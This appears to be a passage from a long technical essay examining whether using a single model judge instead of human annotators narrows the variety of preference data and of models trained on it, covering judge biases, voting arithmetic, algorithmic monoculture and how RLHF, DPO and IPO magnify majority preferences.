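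The story judge had seemed reliable beforehand, when its scores on an older set of 97 stories had a correlation of 0.644 with people's average ratings. Those stories varied much more in quality, and a judge can learn to separate good stories from bad ones without learning how people disagree about two good ones.

### Scores on answers that people rate differently

*Artificial Hivemind* tests judges on such answers, with far more people per item. Its dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains real chatbot requests that allow many good answers. For each of 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. For each request, 25 people also compared the answers in each of ten pairs, which added 12,500 labels, for 31,250 in all.

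The researchers compared people's average ratings of answers with the scores of four model judges, the scores of six reward models, and the probabilities that 56 language models gave to the answers. All three correlated less strongly with the human averages on answers that people disagreed about, and on answers of similar quality, than on the full set.

Part of that drop would occur even if the judges were equally accurate on all answers. Suppose a judge's score is the human average plus a random error of about half a point. If the human averages vary by about one point, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.89 with them. Among answers whose averages vary by only about 0.3 points, the same judge has a correlation of 0.51. The researchers formed their sets of similar-quality answers by removing those with unusually high or low ratings, which narrows the range in the same way.

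Selecting answers that people disagree about also narrows the range of average ratings. An answer can average close to 1 or 5 only if most people agree about it, so contested answers have averages nearer the middle of the scale. Those averages are also less precise, because the 25 ratings behind each one are more spread out. The groups of contested answers were small too, from 2% to 16% of 750 answers, so the smallest contained 15.

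The researchers suggest that reward models give clearly different scores to answers that people, on average, like equally well. The argument about variety depends on this kind of decisiveness. But a correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, not how far apart they are. A judge that gave contested answers almost identical scores, in no particular order, could have the same low correlation as one that gave them widely different scores. To tell these judges apart, researchers would have to compare each judge's score gaps on contested pairs with its gaps on pairs people agree on.

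### Do judges prefer predictable text?

A decisive judge narrows the data most when it picks the same kind of answer on many prompts. It may consistently pick predictable text, because post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable and could also make the model favour such text when judging. Preference labels from people already favour familiar text, and a judge's labels may favour it more.

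Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training gives a judge this taste. The versions of OLMo-2 and Zephyr wrote 1,389 usable stories for ten prompts. The researchers gave each story a surprise score, which is the average −log(probability) of its tokens under an untuned model. A low score means the story was easy to predict. Each judge then compared 200 pairs of stories from the other model family, and the researchers estimated how much a lower surprise score raised a story's chance of winning, with length held fixed.

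Tuning changed the models' writing a good deal but barely changed their judging. Measured by an untuned model from the other family, the stories of the tuned OLMo-2 versions were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than those of the untuned version, and for Zephyr the drop was 24% to 25%. When the models judged which story was better, no tuned judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point.

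That estimate is imprecise because it rests on only ten prompts. The data are compatible with growth of up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. The two stories in each pair also came from different stages of training, so a preference for less predictable writing would look much like a preference for the writing of less heavily trained models.

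The researchers tried to build cleaner pairs from a single model and failed. Raising the temperature made stories less predictable but also less coherent. In one, a river appears on a map but "hasn't existed for centuries" a line later. A judge would be right to reject such a story, so the rejection wouldn't be evidence that the judge prefers predictable writing.

Nik Khah and Bahreini's result concerns the change that post-training causes, so a judge could already have preferred predictable stories before it. Untuned OLMo-2 favoured the more predictable story by about 2.6 points on an average pair, while untuned Zephyr showed no clear preference. They also cite work from 2024 in which model judges scored easily predicted text higher than people did. They did not collect human verdicts on their own pairs, so they could not compare the judges' preferences with people's.

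In the story study, however, the judge almost always chose the reasoning models' stories over their rivals', even though those stories were harder to predict for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in the judge. Overall, the evidence that judges particularly favor predictable text is weak, at least for fiction.

### Other tastes that narrow the data

A judge can make a model's answers more alike even if it rewards unusual text. If it always chose the poem with the strangest metaphor, training would produce many poems with strange metaphors. Each might surprise a reader who saw it alone, but the set would have less variety than one that included plain poems.

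In the story study, stories with shorter sentences received higher scores on most of the five qualities, and the correlation between sentence length and engagement score was −0.70. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. Sentence length can't be the whole explanation, since the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of similar length and the judge still chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs.

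Judges may also favor texts from a particular source. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), a study of training on model-written data, found that two Llama models of different sizes both scored model-written summaries well above human-written ones. Fine-tuning reduced this bias, and human-written data reduced it most, but much of it remained in the larger model. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compares the qualities that language models associate with engaging answers to what users of online platforms engaged with. It finds that the models may give too much weight to explicit logical presentation.

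Some of these tastes may begin as faint patterns in human labels. If people chose the longer answer slightly more than half the time, a reward model trained on their choices might learn to favour length much more strongly than they did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looks for this by comparing how strongly a feature of an answer correlates with people's choices and with the reward model's. A much higher correlation for the model is a sign of amplification. Amplification could reduce variety even when every label came from a person, because it would arise in the step between labels and scores.

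A model judge's preferences are fixed only for a given question. Post-training shifted OLMo-2 towards shorter stories and Zephyr towards longer ones when the models were asked which story was better, but shifted both towards longer stories when they were asked which was more creative. An early tuned version of Zephyr preferred a scrambled version of a story's words to the intact story 87% of the time when asked for the more creative text, but preferred the intact story 88% of the time when asked for the better text.

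### Noise and bias

A single model judge fits Lambert's rule of thumb that human preference labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise here means scatter that averages out as labels accumulate, and bias means an error in one direction that remains however many labels there are.

Suppose 60% of people prefer rhyme, and developers estimate this share from 100 labels, each from a different person. The estimate will typically be off by about 5 points. With 10,000 labels, it will typically be off by about half a point. A judge that always chooses rhyme gives an estimate of 100%, which is 40 points too high however many labels it gives. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) expresses the same idea by separating the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B from the probability that the judge does. More labels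 from the judge improve the estimate of the judge's probability, which may not be the one developers want.

Some scatter in human labels reflects differences in taste, so the rule of thumb misleads anyone who takes it to mean that all scatter is error. When 40 of those 100 people choose free verse because they like it, their labels are noise only if the goal is to learn which form is more popular. Those labels are useful to someone who wants the model to write both forms.

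Human preferences are also more biased than the label "low bias" suggests. Lambert's own book lists systematic biases in human preference data, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and answers that flatter the user. The label "low noise" fits some model judges better than others, as the wide scatter in Llama's paper reviews shows.

Low noise can also make a judge seem more trustworthy than it is. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times to 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Llama's scores had a correlation of 0.275 with the average ratings of nine people, and Qwen's had a correlation of 0.340, so the more repeatable judge agreed less with people. The nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967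 with one another, so the gap came from the judges repeating their own errors, not from differences in taste.

Whether a judge counts as biased depends on what its labels are meant to estimate. In the goldfish example, where 60% of the votes went to rhyme, a judge that always chooses rhyme is right about which form most people prefer but overstates the share who prefer it by 40 percentage points. Judges are usually tested by how often they agree with individual human labels. This judge would match 60% of the votes. A judge that chose rhyme at random 60% of the time would reproduce the split in the population but match only 52% of the votes (0.6² + 0.4²). Developers who select the judge with the highest agreement would therefore choose the one that never picks free verse.

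## Whether one judge selects a narrower set of answers

The fourth premise of the argument is that one judge selects fewer kinds of answers than a group of annotators does. It concerns only which answers they select, before any training, so simple arithmetic can show when it holds.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, each with three good answers, one each in styles A, B and C. Whatever the prompt, 50% of people prefer style A, 30% prefer B and 20% prefer C. The developer keeps only the winning answer to each prompt. If a different person, picked at random, judges the answers to each prompt, the developer will keep about 500 answers in style A, 300 in B and 200 in C. If one model judges all the answers and always picks style A, all 1,000 winners will be in that style.

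The effective number of styles summarises such a set, much as the Vendi Score does for distinct answers:

exp( −Σ p · log p )

Here p is the share of each style in the set, and the sum runs over all styles. The part inside the brackets is the Shannon entropy. The people's set scores 2.8 out of a possible 3 and the judge's scores 1, so the premise holds in this case. But a crowd of people can also produce the same set as the judge.

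### Voting narrows the set as well

Suppose several people judge the answers to each prompt, the answer with the most votes wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Style A then wins more often as the number of people voting increases.

| Who decides each prompt | A | B | C | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random person | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| A vote of 3 people | 56% | 28% | 16% | 2.7 |
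| A vote of 25 people | 86% | 12% | 2% | 1.6 |
| A vote of everyone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| A judge that always prefers A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

Judging every prompt by one rule that always favours the same style narrows the set of selected answers, and a vote among many annotators narrows it as much as a single model judge does. When a different annotator judges each prompt, minority styles are still selected, because annotators favour different styles.

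The comparison between people and a judge therefore depends on how developers use the human labels. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) lists HH-RLHF and PRISM as having one annotator per prompt, so stable minority tastes should survive in those datasets roughly in proportion to how common they are. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 combine the labels of three to five people, but a vote among so few people reduces variety only slightly in this example.

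The loss is greater when answers differ in several ways at once. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes someone who is in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style together. If 60% of people take the majority side on each of these, independently, a large vote always selects the same one of the eight possible combinations, although only 22% of people want exactly that one. Judging by randomly chosen individuals would keep all eight, with an effective number of 7.5.

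Chua and colleagues looked for this effect in their Malaysian data on acceptable answers. The third of the three answers had majority support on 73 of the 107 prompts, almost as many as the first (79) and the second (80). But when they kept only the most accepted answer to each prompt, they kept the first 57 times, the second 36 times and the third 14 times. Four-fifths of the third answer's acceptances were on prompts where a different answer was kept.

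Ties probably explain much of the first answer's lead, because with three participants per prompt, an answer could receive only zero to three acceptances. If participants had accepted answers at random at the overall rate of 65%, and the earlier answer had won every tie, the first, second and third answers would have won about 56, 31 and 19 prompts. The study shows how much support a single-winner rule discards, but it's weak evidence that majority taste determined which answers were selected.

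A model judge can agree with a large group's vote more often than with any one voter. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), the researchers labelled 100 stories by hand to check a model judge. On genre, style and tone, the judge agreed with their pooled labels slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. They note that pooling removes individual annotators' quirks. Their labels described stories rather than recording preferences, but the same pattern appears in the three-style example. Two random people choose the same style on 38% of prompts, while the judge that always prefers A agrees with a random person on 50% and with a vote of everyone on 100%.

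### Single judges that keep more than one style

A judge without a fixed favourite need not narrow the set. If it rates every prompt a tie and the developer picks a winner at random, each style gets a third of the prompts and the effective number is 3. That set is more varied than the one people choose, because style C gets 33% of the prompts though only 20% of people prefer it.

A judge may also prefer different styles for different kinds of request. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 500 requests for advice, 300 for stories and 200 for poems, and the judge always picks style A for advice, B for stories and C for poems. The effective number of styles across the whole set is again 2.8, the same as when people choose. But every chosen story is in style B, so the effective number among stories is 1, compared with 2.8 when people choose. Output variety is about answers to the same prompt, so the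 figure for one kind of request is more relevant, and a count over the whole dataset would not show the loss.

Mistakes can keep minority styles in the set, but they also let in bad answers. Suppose each prompt has a fourth answer that is faulty and that nobody prefers, and that the judge picks at random among the four answers on some prompts and picks A on the rest. For style A's share to fall to 50%, the share of people who prefer it, the judge would have to pick at random on two-thirds of the prompts, and about 170 of the 1,000 chosen answers would be faulty. Careful annotators with different tastes would reach the same 50% without choosing any faulty answers.

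### When one selector replaces many

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies a similar change in hiring. The paper defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms each hire one person, in random order, from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate shared algorithm.

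If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second must take the next candidate in the same ranking, including any errors. Its own evaluator would give it an independent opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, the benefit of independent opinions can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy. For any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people on average if both kept their own evaluators.

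That result depends on scarcity, since a person whom one firm hires is no longer available to the other. Nothing similar happens in preference data, where style A can win on every prompt. What does carry over is that the same candidates may lose every time. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization and measure it with a ratio:

share of candidates whom every selector rejects ÷ share expected if rejections were independent

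The three styles are like applicants for ten jobs, one per prompt, and each job goes to one style. If every style had the same 2/3 chance of losing each prompt, independently of the others, it would lose all ten with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. When a random person decides each prompt, the average probability across the three styles is 4.6%, mostly because C loses all ten 10.7% of the time. When the judge that always prefers A decides, B and C both lose all ten, so the average is 67%. The ratio to the 1.7% baseline is therefore 2.6 for people and 38 for the judge. The ratio for people is above 1 because their tastes lean towards A even without a shared judge.

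Selectors that share only some components do not always behave like a single selector. In the same paper, models trained on shared data reliably failed the same individuals more often than expected by chance. When models shared only the large pretrained model they were built on, the results were mixed and depended on how the researchers had adapted it.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found the effect in 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used screening algorithms from one company, pymetrics. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that sent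 made-up applications to 108 large US companies, the rate of rejection everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets cover different jobs and countries, so the shared vendor may not account for the whole difference.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics have overstated the harm of such exclusion. With a fixed number of jobs, a shared algorithm leaves as many people without work as separate algorithms would. They also doubt that the same people would lose out year after year, because a decent algorithm responds when candidates improve. Neither point gives answers in style C a better chance of being chosen. A judge and a crowd of annotators both choose 1,000 answers, but better writing in style C makes no difference if the judge has a fixed preference for A.

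Hedden and Raghavan also point out that one algorithm can reproduce the decisions of many by combining them. A judge that picked styles at random, each as often as people prefer it, would select a set that scores 2.8. The judge that chose rhyme six times in ten works this way. The narrowing therefore comes from how developers use a single judge, and they could avoid it if they knew how people's preferences were divided.

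The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared algorithm explores too little. They simulated people choosing one after another between two options of unknown quality, each taking whichever had done better so far. When everyone shared records, the group failed to identify the better option more often than when separate groups kept their own. Early bad luck could put everyone off the better option at once. Something similar could happen to a style that a judge never selects, because developers would gather little evidence of how people respond to it.

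### Sets that people and models have picked

A direct test of the premise would give the same candidate answers to a model judge and to many annotators, then compare how varied the two chosen sets are. In the closest experiment, *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) asked 348 people to pick 10 to 15 titles from each of three catalogues, which listed 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. This gave 12,097 choices. For each participant, a GPT-5-mini agent that knew nothing about them then picked the same number of titles from the same catalogues.

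The agent's picks were 2.2 standard deviations more mainstream than people's. Yet each of its lists was about 0.3 standard deviations more varied than a person's, both in how evenly it covered the genres and in how much the titles differed from one another. Giving everyone much the same balanced list of popular titles would produce this pattern.

The argument about variety depends more on how similar the lists are to each other than on how varied each list is. Asking an agent to choose for 348 people is like asking a judge to decide 348 prompts of the same kind, and people's own choices would include many more of the less popular titles than the agent's. But Matz and colleagues measured how popular the titles were, not how many different titles the agent and the people picked, so the size of the loss in variety is unclear.

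A second agent, which received a summary of each participant's ChatGPT history, showed nearly the reverse. Its picks were less mainstream than the participants' own, and its lists were no more varied than theirs on one measure and slightly less varied on the other. The first agent was therefore uniform partly because it made every choice with the same information. Choosing one title at a time, as a judge does when it labels prompts separately, also made the agents' picks more mainstream and their lists less varied than choosing the whole list at once.

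In another part of the study, GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages that a user already followed, a task closer in form to labelling preference pairs. The pages it chose were more popular and covered topics less evenly than random picks from the same pairs, by about 0.2 standard deviations in each case. Users did not choose from these pairs themselves, so their picks might have leaned the same way.

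In *DSArena* (2026), people and three model judges decided the same 500 comparisons between reports by AI agents that analyse data. The study measured their preferences, not the variety of the sets they chose. The judges chose the run with more tool calls (requests to run a program or look something up) 67.9% of the time on average, compared with 60.6% for people, and the run that produced more files 71.7% of the time, compared with 64.9%. People had a stronger preference than the judges for reports with more figures and more pages. The reports chosen by judges would therefore probably be more alike in some respects, and those chosen by people in others.

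In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a model and a human expert ranked the same pool of machine-written research ideas and chose very different favourites. Reviewers tended to score the expert's selection higher, but they were rating quality, not variety.

### What the judge has to choose from

In the three-style example, every prompt came with one answer in each style. In practice, developers often sample the candidates from one model, and if that model nearly always writes in the same style, the choice of judge may matter little.

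Suppose the model writes in style A 90% of the time, in B 7% and in C 3%, and each prompt has two candidates. Both will be in style A on 81% of prompts, where the selector cannot affect the style. Suppose also that people choose between two different styles in the same proportions as before, so that A beats B by 50 to 30. If one random person selects the answer to each prompt, 93% of the selected answers are in style A, and the effective number of styles is 1.35. If the judge that always prefers A selects them, the figures are 99% and 1.06. This gap in effective number is far smaller than the earlier one between 2.8 and 1, but the judge still cuts the share of other styles from 10% to 1%, while people cut it only to 7%.

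Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that real candidate answers are narrow in a similar way. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about answers to everyday prompts. Three of the four answers to each prompt expressed opposing values or a balance between them, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. They used two dimensions in their analysis on which values differ widely around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

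People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored within the range the models covered.

This limits what annotators can choose. If every candidate reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" is secular, nobody can pick a religious one. The paper reports that in 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model included no traditional or survival-minded answer. Its averages across models are somewhat worse for traditional values, with a traditional answer in only 15% of sets and a survival-minded one in 30%.

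As a remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-minded answer to 53%. They then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people.

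The researchers also tested how much the candidates matter when the selector stays the same. They instructed a GPT-4o judge to favour one of the four kinds of values when labelling answers to the PRISM prompts, then fine-tuned models on its choices. When the candidates were sampled independently, the tuned models expressed that value better than the original models only about half the time, which is no better than chance. This was true even when the candidates came from 21 different models. When the candidates came from one model but were deliberately varied, the tuned models did better about 70% to 90% of the time. Favouring a minority value therefore had little effect unless the candidates included that value. The experiment did not compare model judges with people, so it cannot show that candidates matter more than the selector.

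Even a narrow set of candidates can contain alternatives for a selector to keep or remove. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. Among the 617 responses that offered a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river, and the rest used various rarer comparisons. The effective number of comparisons was 1.86, and two random draws from these responses would both be rivers 72% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, and prompting for variety reliably made the answers differ more.

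Selection can also narrow the candidates available later, if developers train a model on the chosen answers and then use it to write new ones. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple mathematical version of this process, in which each answer is a point drawn from a normal distribution. Each round draws new points, keeps those nearest a fixed target, adds them to all the earlier data and fits a new distribution to the combined data. The spread shrinks towards zero, quickly at first and then more slowly, whereas without selection it settles at a positive level. The proof applies to any selector that keeps favouring answers near the same target, so a group of people with a shared preference could have the same effect as a model judge.

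## How much of a split vote survives training

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer a rhyming poem about a goldfish and 40 prefer free verse. Under the usual settings of RLHF and DPO, the theory predicts that a model trained on their labels will hardly ever write free verse. This prediction conflicts with the fifth premise of the argument, that training passes the annotators' mix of tastes on to the model. If the premise were true, the model should write free verse about 40% of the time, while a model trained on the labels of a judge that always picks rhyme should never write it.

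### From votes to output probabilities

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worked out how often a fully trained model gives each of two answers, y and y', when a share p of people prefer y.

The first step is the reward model. If its scores for the two answers differ by d, its average loss on the labels for this pair is

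−p · log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) · log sigmoid(−d)

This is lowest when sigmoid(d) equals p, which makes d equal to log( p / (1 − p) ).

The second step is reinforcement learning, where the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ), as explained earlier. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of this formula. At the maximum, a small change in the probability of any answer brings no gain, so for every answer

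r(y) − β · ( log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for π(y) gives the formula.

The fitted scores make exp( r(y) ) and exp( r(y') ) stand in the ratio p to 1 − p. Substituting them gives the result:

- π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · p^(1/β)
- π(y') is proportional to π₀(y') · (1 − p)^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set β, the strength of the drift penalty, between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the two shares of the vote to a power between 10 and 100. If the starting model gives both answers the same probability, the trained model gives the more popular one this often:

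| Share of people who prefer y | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 75% | 75% | 99.998% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

When β is 1, each answer's share of the model's output equals its share of the vote. When β is 0.1, free verse makes up less than 2% of the output, despite getting 40% of the vote. The less popular answer would then need about 44.5% of the vote to make up a tenth of the output.

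Random errors in a judge's labels preserve the losing answer no better than real disagreement does. AlpacaFarm, a simulator of human feedback, flips 25% of labels at random to imitate human variation. If a judge always prefers rhyme and its labels are flipped at that rate, they match a vote of 75 to 25, and with β at 0.1 the model still writes rhyme 99.998% of the time. Disagreement, whether from taste or chance, preserves variety only when the vote is close to even.

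This removes most of the difference between a judge and a group of people. In the goldfish example, people's labels contain 40 percentage points more free verse than the judge's, but the trained models differ by less than 2 points. In the three-style example, the effective number of styles was 2.8 when random individuals chose. Training with β at 0.1 would cut it to 1.04, close to the judge's 1.

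Developers can't easily tell which pairs divide people evenly enough for both answers to survive training. Four annotators split two against two 37.5% of the time when the population is evenly divided, and 34.6% of the time when it is divided 60 to 40. The two cases look almost the same in the data, but after training, each answer keeps half the output in the first case, while the less popular answer nearly disappears in the second.

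The result also depends on the starting model. If it writes free verse nine times in ten, training on a 60 to 40 vote for rhyme cuts free verse to about 13% of the output. An even vote leaves free verse at 90%, so it preserves the starting model's mix of outputs, which may not match people's tastes.

The calculation assumes that the reward model fits the vote on each pair exactly, and that training reaches the best possible model. It also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

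### Why developers do not simply raise the penalty

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), independently reached a similar conclusion. They imagine that 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another. Without any penalty, a model that maximises the score gives only the first answer, however small its lead. They call this preference collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward model represented people's preferences perfectly.

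Researchers disagree about what to blame. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the drift penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising the average score, which the penalty merely opposes. The formula favours the second account, since a weaker penalty makes the loss worse. What Slocum and colleagues show is that the penalty does two jobs with one setting. It can be split into

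KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = H( π, π₀ ) − H( π )

H(π) is the entropy of the trained model, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more answers. H(π, π₀), the cross-entropy, is lower when the model writes text to which the starting model assigns high probability. Raising β therefore encourages variety, but it also holds the model closer to a starting model that answers requests less well. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) gives this as the reason developers cannot raise β freely.

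How much they lose depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalties from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small Qwen model, using tasks whose solutions a program can check. On tasks called PantryPlan, the strongest penalty preserved a lot of variety, and the model solved 82.5% of the problems within eight attempts. On tasks called MathIR, it solved only 20.7% with the same penalty, compared with 81.6% with the paper's proposed method. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a study of mathematical training, treats even 0.04 as a substantially larger penalty than usual. That penalty delayed the collapse but made accuracy much lower. A penalty of 1, at which the output would match the vote, is far above this range.

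Stopping early leaves the model nearer its starting point, but Xiao and colleagues argue that it can't entirely remove the bias, because the training target still has the wrong proportions. Falling short of the best possible model can even reduce variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained very simple models that chose each token based only on the one before it, and so could not reproduce the ideal distribution of answers exactly. With β at 0.02, 99.6% of their outputs were valid, but their distance from the ideal distribution averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other models of the same kind came as close as 0.36, so training had settled on a few safe outputs when such a model could have covered more.

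### Training on the chosen answers alone

Fine-tuning on the chosen answers, by contrast, preserves the split in the best-fitting model, which gives each kind of answer the same share that it has in the data. If a different person picks the poem for each prompt and 60% of the chosen poems rhyme, that model writes rhyming poems 60% of the time. If the judge that always picks rhyme chooses the poems instead, the model writes rhyming poems 100% of the time. The fifth premise therefore holds in full for this method, and a difference between the selected sets carries over to the models.

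Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested the unanimous case with questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers that express opposite sides of a cultural value, which in the trip example is comfort with uncertainty. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 towards each side of six such values, training each copy only on answers from one side. The trained side's answer became the more likely one for an average of 100% of new questions, including those about work and family, subjects the researchers had left out of the training data.

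Rejection sampling copies the proportions only if people pick the winners. Suppose the model writes ten poems per prompt, each equally likely to be rhyme or free verse, and a reward model gives every rhyming poem a slightly higher score. A free-verse poem will win only if all ten are in free verse, which happens about once in a thousand prompts. The minority's preference for free verse is then almost absent from the fine-tuning data, even if the reward model learned its scores from people who disagreed.

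### When every label agrees

If a judge always prefers rhyme, no finite score gap minimises the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss on the judge's labels is −log sigmoid(d), where d is the score gap. It always falls as d grows, from 0.31 at d = 1 to 0.007 at d = 5 and 0.00005 at d = 10. In practice the gap stays finite because developers stop training after a limited number of steps or add regularisation, which penalises extreme values.

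When some labels are flipped, the best-fitting gap is finite. It equals log( (1 − e) / e ), where e is the share of labels that contradict the judge's preference. That is 4.6 with 1% of labels flipped, 2.2 with 10%, 1.1 with 25% and 0.2 with 45%. Even a much smaller gap can leave the losing answer very unlikely, because reinforcement learning divides the gap by β. At a β of 0.1, a gap of 1.1 becomes 11, which makes the winner about 59,000 times as likely as the loser if they started equally likely.

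For DPO, unanimous labels can make the penalty ineffective. DPO's loss contains β multiplied by a difference in log-probabilities. If that product can grow without limit, the rejected answer's probability goes to zero for any positive β. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) describes this as DPO ignoring the penalty and overfitting the preference data. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) adds that DPO also removes the regularisation that RLHF gets from its separate reward model.

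The problem also arises with human labels. Most preference pairs carry a single label, so training treats each pair as unanimous, whoever labelled it. A model can learn that people disagree only from similar pairs on which different people chose differently. If it memorises each pair separately, DPO can lower the probability of every rejected answer.

Dierking and colleagues' results fit this account. They used DPO to train GPT-4.1 mini on unanimous labels, with penalties from 2 down to 0.05. At every setting, the model came to favour the trained side on nearly all new questions. But they counted the questions on which the trained side's answer was the likelier of the two, so a probability of 51% counted the same as one of 99%. Their results therefore don't show whether the other answer's probability approached zero.

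Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, avoids the endless push. It replaces DPO's loss with the square of the distance between a measured gap and a fixed target:

( log[ π(A) / π₀(A) ] − log[ π(B) / π₀(B) ] − 1/(2β) )²

With β at 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5. If two answers start out equally likely, a unanimous preference still leaves the rejected one about 0.7% of the output. When labels for the same pair conflict, minimizing the squared loss averages their targets. A vote of 60 to 40 therefore gives a gap of 1 and leaves the less popular answer 27%, compared with less than 2% under the usual objective. But a vote of 75 to 25 leaves it only about 8%, so IPO also exaggerates majorities at this setting.

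### What reward models learn from divided votes

The formula assumes that a reward model scores two answers close together when people disagree about which is better, and far apart when they agree. Zhang and colleagues, who classified the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also tested this assumption. They trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B either on the majority's verdict for each pair, which is the usual practice when a pair has several labels, or on every annotator's label separately. They compared the models' score gaps on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

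Both versions separated the answers in divided pairs about as decisively as those in agreed pairs. In HelpSteer2, one kind of reward model predicts people's ratings on a 1-to-5 scale. When trained on combined labels, it scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart on agreed pairs and 1.22 on divided ones. The gap was 1.34 on pairs where each answer had someone who significantly preferred it, so stronger disagreement went with a slightly larger gap.

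Using every label made the reward models less confident, even on pairs where annotators agreed. The rating model's average gap on agreed pairs fell from 1.57 to 0.68. For Bradley-Terry models trained on MultiPref, the average probability given to the preferred answer fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs, where the ideal is close to 100%. It fell from 66% to 58% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie, where the ideal is 50%. Some excess over 50% is inevitable, because the researchers always counted the answer with the higher score as the preferred one. But reinforcement learning would magnify this excess too. With β at 0.1, a tied pair scored at 66% would end up at about 99.9%.

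A prompted model judge was similarly decisive, naming a winner on 73.8% of the divided pairs in MultiPref and 73.1% of the agreed ones. In HelpSteer2, it named a winner on 57.3% of the divided pairs and 64.6% of the agreed ones. A reward model can therefore turn annotators' split votes into something much like a single judge's verdicts, even before the language model is trained.

Dierking and colleagues simulated disagreement in data that had one label per question, as in HH-RLHF and PRISM. They gave a random 25% or 45% of the questions the opposite label, trained a reward model on 219 to 254 questions for each value, and then trained language models on the resulting scores.

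With a quarter of the labels reversed, the reward models still gave the majority's side the higher score on at least 92% of the training questions, so their scores went against most of the dissenting labels. We would expect this when one side wins on most similar questions, but it means that a reward model can lose minority tastes even when collecting one opinion per prompt has kept them in the data.

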